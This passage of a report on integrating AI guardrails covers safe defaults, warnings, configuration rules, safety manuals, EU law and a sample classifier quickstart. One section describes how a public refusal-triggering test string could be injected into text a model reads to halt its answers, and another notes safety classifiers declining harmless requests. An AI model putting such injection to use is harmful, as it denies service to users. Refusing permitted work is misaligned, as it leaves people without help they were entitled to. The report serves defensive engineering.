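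*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often restricted mode rejects real models. The study examined 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function outside the permitted list. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in one month.

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a developer who tries to load such a model gets an error message with two options. The first is to turn off restricted mode. Loading the file "will likely succeed" that way, but the file may be able to run any code. The second, safer option is to permit only the functions the file needs. PyTorch tells developers to use either option only if they trust the file's source.

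Some library maintainers turned PyTorch's restricted mode off for all their users. Flair, a library for analyzing text, does this in its loading function because its models need functions that aren't on the mode's allowed list. One of those models, which finds names in English text, has more than a million downloads. People who load it through Flair load it without the restrictions and never see PyTorch's error.

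The new default still seems worthwhile. About 85% of the sampled repositories work in restricted mode, so developers can load their models more safely without reading documentation. Nobody appears to have counted how many developers turned the mode off.

Safe-sounding settings can also make users overconfident. In a survey for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found that practitioners tended to trust settings with security-related names. They also found six previously unknown flaws in model-sharing tools that their makers promoted as secure, including some in the "safe mode" of the AI library Keras. PyTorch's restricted mode also had a flaw that could let a malicious file run code, according to a Debian bug report, and PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0.

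Guardrail suppliers could make similar changes. NVIDIA could make checking streamed text before sending it the default, and OpenAI could make its Guardrails library raise an error when a check can't run. PyTorch's experience suggests that developers notice a stricter default because it breaks their code, whereas Google's change to Gemini's filters was silent.

### Settings that every request must include

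A safe setting protects a product only if it applies to every request, and developers can miss some. The safety classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sometimes decline harmless technical requests, and developers can have the API retry those requests on another model. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that no account-wide switch turns on this fallback. Each request must include the setting, and features such as retry buttons often build their own requests without it.

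Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a "default" value, added by November 2026, that selects the recommended model for each type of refusal. Developers no longer have to maintain a list of models, but they still have to include the setting in each request. The name could mislead some developers into thinking it applies automatically.

If a developer forgets this setting, the user doesn't get an answer, but forgetting a guardrail would remove a protection. Anthropic's SDK also offers a safer pattern that lets developers configure the retry once for all message requests sent through the same client. A guardrail supplier could use this pattern too, although requests that bypass the client would still go unchecked.

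### Warnings from the library itself

A library can also warn developers when they make a mistake. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, using PyCrypto, the encryption library that had the worst security results in the earlier Python experiment. They modified it to print a warning when a program used certain weak methods. The warning identified the line of code, explained the risk, included secure replacement code and showed how to turn the warning off.

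The 53 participants, nearly all professional developers, had to create an encryption key, store it and encrypt a text. Some used the modified library and others the original. With the modified library, 50.7% of solutions were secure, compared with 26.9% for the original.

The researchers also compared only those cases in which a participant's code triggered the warning or would have triggered it:

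| Library | Cases | Fixed | Left insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With warnings | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Original | 22 | 1 | 21 |

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 11 warned cases, the true share of fixes could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 90%. The comparison of all solutions is less certain because 78% of the people who started with the modified library dropped out, compared with 55% for the original. Only five of those who dropped out had seen a warning, so the warnings probably caused few people to leave, but those who stayed may have been more persistent or skilled in one group than in the other.

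The warnings appeared in only half of the 22 insecure cases in the warning group. The researchers hadn't written warnings for every mistake, and some participants chose a type of encryption that the modification didn't cover. Two others had trouble turning the suggested code into a working program, so a warning with ready-made code may also need a fuller example.

A guardrail library could warn about some connection errors in the same way. OpenAI's Agents SDK could print a message when it skips a guardrail, and AWS could do the same for untagged requests. But OpenAI's moderation service can't detect that the homework chatbot sends flagged answers to students, because the developer's program does this after the service has replied.

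Guardrail warnings would also be harder to get right. PyCrypto's warnings never gave a false alarm, because the methods they covered were always weak. But a warning about parallel guardrails would be unnecessary for an agent that only writes text. Developers who see the same warning in harmless cases may learn to ignore it. Gorski and colleagues did not test the effect of repeated exposure.

PyTorch's `torch.hub.load` function downloads a model together with code to run it. By default, it used to show only a warning before running code from unfamiliar sources. According to PyTorch's *torch 2.11.0*, it now asks for confirmation first. This works for a developer at a keyboard, but not for a program running on a server with nobody there to respond.

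### Programs that look for misuse

Automated tools can find mistakes without waiting for the developer to run the code. Ben Amor, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *MLmisFinder*, built a program that reads a project's source code and looks for seven misuses of AI services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Three reviewers checked 107 projects by hand and found 340 misuses, which the researchers used to measure the program's precision and recall. They then ran it on 817 projects:

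| Misuse | Precision | Recall | Share of the 817 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not monitoring changes in incoming data | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Not checking that training and test data have the same structure | 99% | 100% | 97% |
| Sending items singly instead of in batches | 90% | 90% | 48% |
| Not handling limits on the number of requests | 100% | 92.6% | 36% |
| Not setting a rule for stopping training early | 81% | 100% | 24% |
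| Not saving training progress | 80% | 100% | 17% |
| Misreading the service's output | 100% | 76.2% | 1.5% |

The overall figures, 96.7% precision and 97% recall, are higher than the plain averages of the seven rows because common misuses count for more. The two most common are also easy to detect. If 98% of projects don't monitor their incoming data, a program that flagged every project would be right 98% of the time. Some projects that appear not to monitor their data may do so in a separate service, which the program can't inspect.

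The last row is the most relevant to moderation. There, the program missed almost a quarter of the cases, but it still did better than an earlier checker by Wan and colleagues, which had 17.3% precision and 56.2% recall on the projects it could process.

The program's rule for misread output looks for code that uses only some of the values it needs. It should catch JournalBot, which reads the sentiment score and ignores the magnitude. But the rule doesn't check how the code combines the two values, so code that reads both and applies a poor cutoff could still pass.

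None of the seven rules covers guardrails. A rule that only checked whether a program reads the `flagged` field would pass the homework chatbot, because the chatbot prints that field. A useful rule would look for a condition that withholds flagged answers, but that condition may be hard to find if it is in another file.

### Rules for cloud accounts

Security companies also sell or publish rules that check a customer's cloud account settings. Prowler's rule for Amazon Bedrock requires the prompt-attack filter to be set to its highest strength. Datadog's *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Prompt Attack filter enabled* describes a rule that also checks whether a company's agents use a guardrail with that setting.

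The second check matters because Bedrock keeps fixed versions of each agent, and products call these versions through names called aliases. A company could add a strong guardrail to its newest version while an alias still points to an older one without it. Datadog's rule requires every alias to point to a version whose guardrail blocks prompt attacks at high sensitivity in text and images.

Neither rule can detect missing tags, because both inspect stored settings and the application builds its prompts as it runs. Detecting missing tags would require inspecting the application's code or its requests.

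These rules are still useful for large companies, since one administrator can check hundreds of guardrails without reading any code. But they treat the highest strength as correct for every product. A company that lowered the strength because of false alarms would fail the rule even if its choice was reasonable.

### A harmless file that sets off the alarm

For decades, the EICAR test file has been a simple way to check an antivirus installation. It is a harmless 68-byte program that prints a short message. According to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, most antivirus products react to it as if it were a virus and usually report it under an obvious name such as "EICAR-AV-Test".

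AMTSO, an antivirus testing organization, has a web page called *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* that starts downloading a test file when someone opens it. If the download succeeds, the user's protection is either misconfigured or does not follow industry best practice.

The test works because suppliers have agreed to detect the file. If a product that supports it lets the file through, the cause is probably a faulty installation rather than poor detection. AMTSO's *Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti Malware Testing* (2018) explains that the file shows whether the software is installed correctly and what it does when it finds a virus. The file doesn't measure how well the software detects real viruses, since a product that recognized only this file would pass. In the formula for harm stopped, such a test can check coverage, timing and action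 on the verdict, but not recall.

Few AI services seem to document a test input that triggers a refusal. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* included one, a special string that let developers test how their applications handled refusals. When Anthropic's classifiers stop a streamed answer, the application receives a "refusal" signal without a message for the user. The application then has to provide its own message and remove the declined request from the conversation.

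The string also gave attackers a way to disrupt applications. As Frichette explains in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, anyone who got it into text the model would read could stop the model from answering. If the application kept the string in its history, later requests would fail too. Anthropic had disabled this behavior by May 2026, and by November the string was gone from the current version of its guide.

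Developers still need a test because, as Anthropic's guide explains, a refusal arrives as a successful response, so monitoring that counts only errors won't detect it. The guide's sample code includes the steps for handling a refusal, but its test message is "Hello", which shouldn't cause one. Developers can instead give their program a saved copy of the guide's example refusal response. This tests how the program reacts, but not whether a classifier checked the text.

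A private test string would avoid much of the risk of a public one. On Bedrock, for example, an integrator could add a random string to the list of banned words and test coverage with it, and an attacker could not easily guess the string. However, this would test only the word filter, not the prompt-attack filter. A supplier could solve this by letting customers register a separate test string for each filter.

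### Choices that no default can settle

The right threshold and the acceptable delay depend on the product. Checking streamed text before showing it may be worth the delay in a homework chatbot but too slow for live captions. Also, no setting can make a detector accurate in a language it handles badly.

A strict default can also backfire if integrators turn it off. Suppose a supplier has to choose between the two thresholds in the forum example, with recall of 90% and 60%. A share q of integrators would turn the stricter filter off completely, and nobody would turn off the more lenient one. If all products have the same amount of harmful traffic, the strict default stops more harm overall when

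0.9 × (1 − q) > 0.6

or when q is less than one third. The calculation leaves out the cost of false alarms, which is the main reason to turn a filter off. It also assumes that integrators either accept the default or disable the filter, although many would adjust it if they knew how.

If no default threshold suits most products, a supplier could reject any request that does not set one. That would prevent an integrator from unknowingly using an unsuitable default. But a developer in a hurry would probably copy the value from an example, so the supplier would still have to explain how to choose a threshold.

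### Errors that each remedy can prevent

Safer defaults, warnings and automated checks work best where the correct behavior is the same for most products, or where the supplier can detect the mistake. The table applies them to errors from the earlier cases. Most of these remedies are proposals, and nobody appears to have tested them on guardrails.

| Integration error | Possible remedy | What the integrator still has to decide |
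|---|---|---|
| The product sends flagged answers to users | An SDK that withholds them by default | What to show instead |
| Users see streamed text before the check | Checking first by default | How much delay is acceptable |
| The product treats a failed check as a pass | An error by default | What may continue during an outage |
| The prompt-attack filter receives no tagged text | A warning or error from the service | Which text is untrusted |
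| The SDK skips a guardrail on a middle agent | A warning when the program runs | Which tools need their own checks |
| An account's filter is weak or off | A configuration rule | Whether the highest strength suits the product |
| The code ignores one of two necessary scores | A program that inspects the code | How to combine the scores |
| The threshold doesn't suit the product's users | A required choice | Which errors matter more, and by how much |

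The last column shows where explanation is still necessary. For example, when PyTorch rejects a model file with an error message, the developer learns immediately that something is wrong but still has to decide whether to trust the file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found widespread confusion among developers about such trust settings, so many may need more help than the message provides.

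## What an integration guide for an AI safety component must contain

To make the choices that defaults leave open, integrators need facts about the component, such as how often a detector misses threats in Polish. An integration guide must supply those facts and state the conditions under which the component works. Documentation research, safety manuals for industrial equipment, and European law each offer part of a model for such a guide.

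### What developers want from documentation

Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020), in *Requirements of API Documentation*, collected recommendations from 21 earlier studies and sorted them into 34 kinds of content in five groups:

| Group | Kinds of content | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How to use the API | 12 | Quickstarts, code snippets, explanations of errors |
| When to choose it | 7 | Purpose, limitations, comparisons with similar APIs |
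| Concepts behind it | 3 | Definitions of technical terms |
| Support | 6 | Troubleshooting hints, diagrams, licence terms |
| Presentation | 6 | Search, links between related pages |

They then asked 104 developers how useful each of the 34 kinds was. Of these, 28 scored in the top two of five bands, and the other six, including explanations that connect an API to the concepts of its field, scored in the middle one. Suppliers of moderation services can expect similarly middling ratings for a page on what a score means, although misreading scores causes errors. They could instead explain the score beside the line of code that uses it.

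The researchers also compared the list with the documentation of image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft as of March 2019. None of the three had a diagram of how its parts fit together or quick links between related components. Only Amazon offered troubleshooting hints, and only for video. Amazon's release notes had not changed since 2017, although such services can add labels or change their confidence scores without warning. Cummaudo and colleagues recommended that release notes list changes to labels, that each service put all its limits on one page, and that the `score` field link to an explanation of probability.

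The survey measured what developers say they want, which may differ from what prevents mistakes. The newer studies of moderation services and coding models add two requirements specific to AI: better guidance on thresholds, and several varied examples instead of one.

None of the 34 kinds specifically covers what a product should do when a component fails or responds too late. The closest are explanations of errors and limitations. Engineers who build safety equipment cover this in a separate document.

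### Safety manuals and assumptions of use

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a boiler before it explodes. According to the 61508 Association's *FS Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022), any component whose maker claims compliance with the standard must have a safety manual with all the information needed to integrate it.

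Suppose a factory buys a pressure sensor for a boiler. A controller reads the sensor's signal and closes the fuel valve if the pressure rises too high. The sensor's safety manual sets three conditions: the controller must treat a missing signal as a fault and close the valve, the valve must close within two seconds, and the factory must test the sensor once a year.

The yearly test affects how much protection the factory gets. Some faults give no sign until somebody tests the sensor or the pressure rises. If such faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and the factory tests the sensor every T hours, the average probability that the sensor fails when needed is approximately

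λ × T ÷ 2

because a fault that occurs at a random time between two tests lasts for half the interval on average. With an invented rate of one fault per million hours, yearly testing gives a probability of about 0.0044, or one in 230. Testing every ten years gives 0.044, or one in 23. The factory has the same sensor in both cases, but the risk is ten times as high if it ignores the manual.

A certificate without reliability data is of little use to the engineer designing the system. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Project Engineers Hymn sheet* (2023) calls a certificate that lacks this data and the basis of the assessment "a waste of paper". The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, part of a standard for communication between industrial machines, lists what a device's manual must include, including instructions for configuring and testing the device, its probability of failure, and how to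 calculate its response time.

Makers of car parts may also not know how a part will be used, because the same chip may control the brakes in one car and the windows in another. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, lets a supplier develop a part as a "safety element out of context", based on stated assumptions about the final vehicle. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) gives timing limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle as examples of these assumptions of use. In the safety manual for some of its chips, Microchip requires integrators to fulfil all of the assumptions of use.

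For example, a chip in a car might detect errors in its own memory and send a warning signal, which its designers assume another part of the car will respond to within 50 milliseconds. If the carmaker never connects the signal, the chip still detects every error, but the car doesn't respond. The homework chatbot has the same fault, since it does nothing when a harmful answer is flagged.

Like the chip maker, a guardrail supplier doesn't know what its customers will build. It too could list its assumptions of use, for instance that the customer's product waits for the guardrail's result before showing any text, and that it sends the guardrail retrieved web pages as well as users' messages.

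The numbers in IEC 61508 transfer less well to guardrails than the list of conditions does. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor wears out, but a guardrail misses a message because of how the message is worded, and attackers look for wordings that it misses. Its recall in a product may therefore differ from its recall on a test set. IEC 61508 also requires an independent assessment, whereas a guardrail supplier can publish a guide that nobody outside the company has checked.

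Safety manuals also take work to produce. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* reports that the idea of a safety element out of context puzzled component makers at first, and that many criticized the car standard for it. Most have since adapted, but they have to write a lot of documentation.

### What European law requires suppliers to explain

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applications. Article 13 requires the company that puts such a system on the market to supply instructions that let customers interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include the system's expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it.

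These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

Article 13 covers what the provider tells its customers. Article 25(4), which has the same postponed dates, applies to a company that supplies a guardrail to that provider. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and any supplier of the system's components must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The European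 Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages exempt suppliers to publish documentation such as model cards, which are short descriptions of a model.

Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to give integrators up-to-date documentation that enables "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its release date, how it interacts with other software, and the maximum size of its inputs. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, which also lists an exemption for some open-source models. A small classifier that only detects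 attacks is probably not a general-purpose model.

Annex II of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software sold in Europe, requires suppliers to describe a product's security properties, foreseeable circumstances that create significant cybersecurity risks, how to install security updates, and when support ends. If the product is meant to be integrated into another, the supplier must also provide what the integrator needs to meet the Act's security requirements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on December 11, 2027. They fit a downloadable prompt-attack detector better than a hate speech filter, whose mistakes are not usually a cybersecurity matter. A moderation service that runs only on the supplier's servers may fall outside the Act.

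A supplier's duties therefore depend on the customer's product as well as on the guardrail:

| Guardrail | Product | Supplier's duty to inform the integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial moderation service | Homework chatbot | Probably none under Articles 13 and 25(4) |
| Commercial moderation service | Program that screens job applications | A written agreement, from December 2, 2027 |
| Open-source classifier | Program that screens job applications | None under Article 25(4) |
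| General-purpose model that acts as a guardrail | Any | Annex XII documentation, since August 2, 2025, with an exemption for some open-source models |
| Commercial attack detector that customers download | Any | Cyber Resilience Act instructions, from December 11, 2027 |

The homework chatbot probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's education category covers tasks such as grading and admissions. A self-harm filter might fit the Act's new definition of "safety component", which includes parts intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. But a safety component of a product makes the AI system high-risk only if the product falls under certain EU safety laws and needs an outside assessment, and an ordinary chatbot does not meet those conditions.

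Even where Article 25(4) applies, it doesn't specify what the written agreement should contain. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) proposes that suppliers publish general information, always with the version it covers, and share sensitive information such as performance results privately. Schnurr also argues that the duty should arise only when the supplier has a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. That would protect suppliers who don't know where their components end up, but a guardrail supplier could avoid the duty by selling only through intermediaries, unless each company in the chain passed the information on. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells a content filter and would benefit from a narrow duty.

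The new regulation's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent may do more for guardrail documentation. A company whose image generator could foreseeably produce such images needs adequate safeguards, and the European Union lists "runtime prompt guardrails" as an example. The safeguards must either "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A benchmark score for the guardrail tested alone would be weak evidence of that, so the company has a legal reason to ask the supplier how to test the guardrail once it is installed.

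### Twelve items and the errors they prevent

The specification below draws on these sources and on the integration errors in the earlier cases. The items on timing, failure behavior and tests are modeled on safety manuals. Documentation research supports the items on sample code, limits and release notes, and the AI Act's requirements support the item on known limitations.

| Item | What the guide should state | Error it prevents |
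|---|---|---|
| Scope and known gaps | Harms, languages and types of content the detector can assess, and what it often misses | Reading a score of 0 as safe when the detector never assessed the content |
| Position | Where in the product the check belongs | Attaching a guardrail to an agent for which it never runs |
| Traffic covered | Whether it checks messages, web pages, tool calls, tool results and answers, and under which settings | Leaving a web page with hidden instructions unchecked |
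| Timing | Whether the product waits for the result, and typical and slowest delays | Deleting a file before the tripwire stops the run |
| Failure | What the program receives after an outage, a timeout or a wrong setting | Treating a failed check as a pass |
| Threshold data | Recall and false positive rate at several thresholds, by category and language | Copying 0.5 without knowing its effect |
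| Input limits | Maximum length and what happens to the rest | Checking only the start of a long document |
| Defaults and their history | Every default, with the date and version of each change | Losing a filter when moving to a new model |
| Sample code | A complete program that blocks harmful text and that the supplier tests | Printing a flag and sending the text anyway |
| Test input | Text that must trigger the check | Releasing a product whose guardrail isn't connected |
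| Monitoring | Which counts to compare and which errors should raise an alarm | Running for days with a broken filter |
| Updates | How to stay on one version, and what to test before switching | Keeping a threshold that no longer suits the model |

Suppliers can reasonably publish known gaps that affect ordinary users and send details of specific evasion tricks only to customers. If a supplier announces that its detector misses threats in Polish, some people will write threats in Polish. But attackers can find this gap themselves with a few dozen messages, whereas an integrator who doesn't speak Polish may never notice it.

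Threshold data need the most work from the supplier. Suppose a supplier publishes this table for an invented text classifier called Tansy, which detects threats:

| Threshold | Recall, English | False positive rate, English | Recall, Polish | False positive rate, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 94% | 6% | 71% | 9% |
| 0.60 | 88% | 2% | 55% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 0.4% | 31% | 1% |

An integrator with Polish users can see that a threshold of 0.60 would miss almost half of the threats, and even 0.40 would miss more than a quarter. The supplier should also give the number of texts used to calculate each figure, so integrators can judge its margin of error.

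An entry in the history of defaults should give both the new value and the effect of the change, so that an integrator can act on it without reading the rest of the guide. For Tansy, it might read: "October 2026: default threshold raised from 0.50 to 0.60. Recall for English threats falls from 91% to 88%. To keep the old behavior, set the threshold to 0.50."

A supplier can keep each code sample in a file that its build system tests before every release, and generate the documentation page from that file. The test must include a text that the sample should block, a text that it should let through, and a case where the check itself fails. The homework guardrail with the reversed condition ran without an error, but it would have failed a test with one math question and one ordinary support question.

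### A quickstart before and after

The original quickstart for Tansy says that the classifier detects threats, and gives this code:

```python
from tansy import Client

client = Client()
result = client.check("I'm going to hurt you.")
print(result.score)
```

The program prints 0.91. A developer who copies it into a chatbot has a score in a log and no protection.

The revised quickstart opens with three sentences: "Tansy detects threats in English and, less reliably, in Polish. It does not check images or detect prompt injection. Wait for its result before you show text to a user or let a tool act on it." The code follows immediately:

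```python
import os
from tansy import Client, CheckFailed

# For English chat between adults. Other uses: see the threshold table.
guard = Client(model="tansy-2026-10", threshold=0.60,
               long_text="split", timeout=2.0)

BLOCKED = "Sorry, I can't help with that."
UNAVAILABLE = "Something went wrong. Please try again."

def reply(message, ask_model):
    try:
        if guard.check(message).flagged:
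            return BLOCKED
        answer = ask_model(message)
        if guard.check(answer).flagged:
            return BLOCKED
        return answer
    except CheckFailed:
        return UNAVAILABLE

# Run after every change, with the test phrase you registered.
phrase = os.environ["TANSY_TEST_PHRASE"]
assert reply(phrase, lambda message: "Hello") == BLOCKED
assert reply("Hello", lambda message: phrase) == BLOCKED
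```

The function `reply` takes the user's message and the developer's own function for calling the language model. The changes have these purposes:

| Changed line | Reason |
|---|---|
| Comment about English chat | Warns a developer with other users that the sample threshold may not suit them |
| `model="tansy-2026-10"` | Keeps the same model until the developer has tested a newer one |
| `threshold=0.60` | Makes the threshold visible to anyone who reviews the code, and protects it from a change of default |
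| `long_text="split"` | Checks a long text in segments instead of only its beginning |
| `timeout=2.0` | Turns a check that takes more than two seconds into a failed check |
| `BLOCKED` and `UNAVAILABLE` | Give the user a message instead of a crash or an empty screen |
| First `if` and its `return` | Stop a harmful message before the language model or any tool receives it |
| Second `if` and its `return` | Withhold a harmful answer, which the original program never checked |
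| `return answer` | Releases the answer only after both checks have passed |
| `CheckFailed`, in the import and the `except` line | Blocks the reply if either check fails |
| `import os` and `phrase` | Read a private test phrase from the server's settings, so that it doesn't appear in the code |
| First `assert` | Fails if the program doesn't check the user's message |
| Second `assert` | Fails if the program doesn't check the model's answer |

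The customer registers the test phrase with the supplier so that the classifier always flags it. Like the EICAR file, the phrase tests the installation, not the detector's accuracy. A third test with a misspelled model name would show whether the program blocks replies when the check fails to run. In a real project, developers would keep these tests in a separate file.

Below the code, the guide explains how to monitor the product. If N messages arrive and the first check blocks b of them, the program should make

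N + (N − b) = 2N − b

checks, provided that none fail. For 10,000 messages, of which the first check blocks 150, that is 19,850 checks. If the supplier's usage page shows only 10,000, the product probably isn't checking its answers.

This quickstart suits a chatbot that uses no tools and shows each answer only once it is finished. The supplier should state that limit directly above the code and link to one complete program for streaming and another for tool calls.

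### Length, upkeep and unread pages

The revised code has 21 non-blank lines, compared with four in the original. Some developers will choose a product with a shorter quickstart, so a supplier that documents its component honestly may lose customers to one that doesn't. An SDK could reduce the difference by putting most of the 21 lines into a single function that checks both texts and blocks by default.

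A complete guide would also be long, and developers skip text even in short ones, so the twelve items shouldn't all go on the first page. Anything that affects every product belongs in the sample code, where developers will copy it even if they skip the text. Conditions that affect only some products can go in a comment beside the relevant line, with a link. The full threshold tables and the history of defaults can go on reference pages, since integrators need them mainly when they choose a setting or change versions.

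Maintaining the guide may take more work than writing it. If a supplier publishes a sample in two programming languages and four human languages, it has eight copies to correct after every change. If an editor correctly updates each copy 95% of the time, the chance that all eight are right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Generating the translated pages from the same two tested code files would leave only two samples to maintain.

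A supplier could also misuse a list of assumptions to shift blame. For example, it could require integrators to review every message by hand, knowing that nobody will, and cite that condition after an accident. One safeguard is to pair each condition with a test that an ordinary customer can run, such as testing whether a product waits for the safety component's check. This would exclude conditions such as "use responsibly", which can't be tested and don't tell the integrator what to do.

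### Who pays for open-source guides

The AI Act's exemption is reasonable for volunteers, who earn nothing from a free classifier and might stop publishing it if they had to negotiate agreements with strangers. But a company that builds the classifier into a hiring program still has to meet its own duties under the Act. Because no supplier owes the company information, it has to measure the classifier's accuracy and find its limits itself.

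If 40 companies each spend five days on the same measurements, they spend 200 working days in total. A shared 20-day study would give them all the same data, but each company would prefer to let the others pay for it. A foundation could collect contributions from the companies that use the classifier, or a cloud company that charges for hosting it could document it as part of the service. Companies could also contribute their test results to the project, as they already contribute code. Large companies such as Meta and NVIDIA, which release free guardrails partly to attract developers to their other products, need less outside money.

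Volunteers with little time should start with the sample code, the input limits and the known gaps, which take hours rather than weeks to write. Reliable threshold data in several languages take longer because they require thousands of labelled texts.

### Watching developers and agents use the guide

Cummaudo and colleagues proposed an experiment in which half the developers would use a service's existing documentation and half an improved version. They planned to record the sessions and measure productivity. For a safety component, the more important measure is how much protection the finished product provides.

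As in the guardrail experiment proposed earlier, a supplier could ask developers to complete an unfinished chatbot and then test each finished one. An observer would record which pages each participant opened, what they copied and which settings they changed. The tests should include a harmful message, a harmful answer from a simulated model, a long document with a threat at the end, a harmless message, and an ordinary message during a simulated outage. The supplier should also ask participants what their chatbot does when a check fails, because a wrong answer reveals a misunderstanding even if the copied code handles the failure correctly.

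A few participants are enough to find common problems. If a share p of developers would make a certain mistake, the chance that at least one of n participants makes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five participants, the chance of seeing a mistake at least once is 83% if 30% of developers would make it, but only 41% if 10% would. With 20 participants, the chance of seeing the rarer mistake rises to 88%.

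A supplier can run larger tests with coding agents, repeating the same task hundreds of times. It can then delete one warning or example from the guide, repeat the runs and count how many more chatbots fail, much as Chen and colleagues did with the parts of a documentation page. The formula is less reliable here because runs of the same model are not independent and may all make the same mistake, so the supplier should use agents built on several different models. An agent may also rely on an older version of the guide from its training data. This isn't a problem for a new product such as Tansy, but for an established one the supplier should check whether the finished code contains settings that appear only in the old version.
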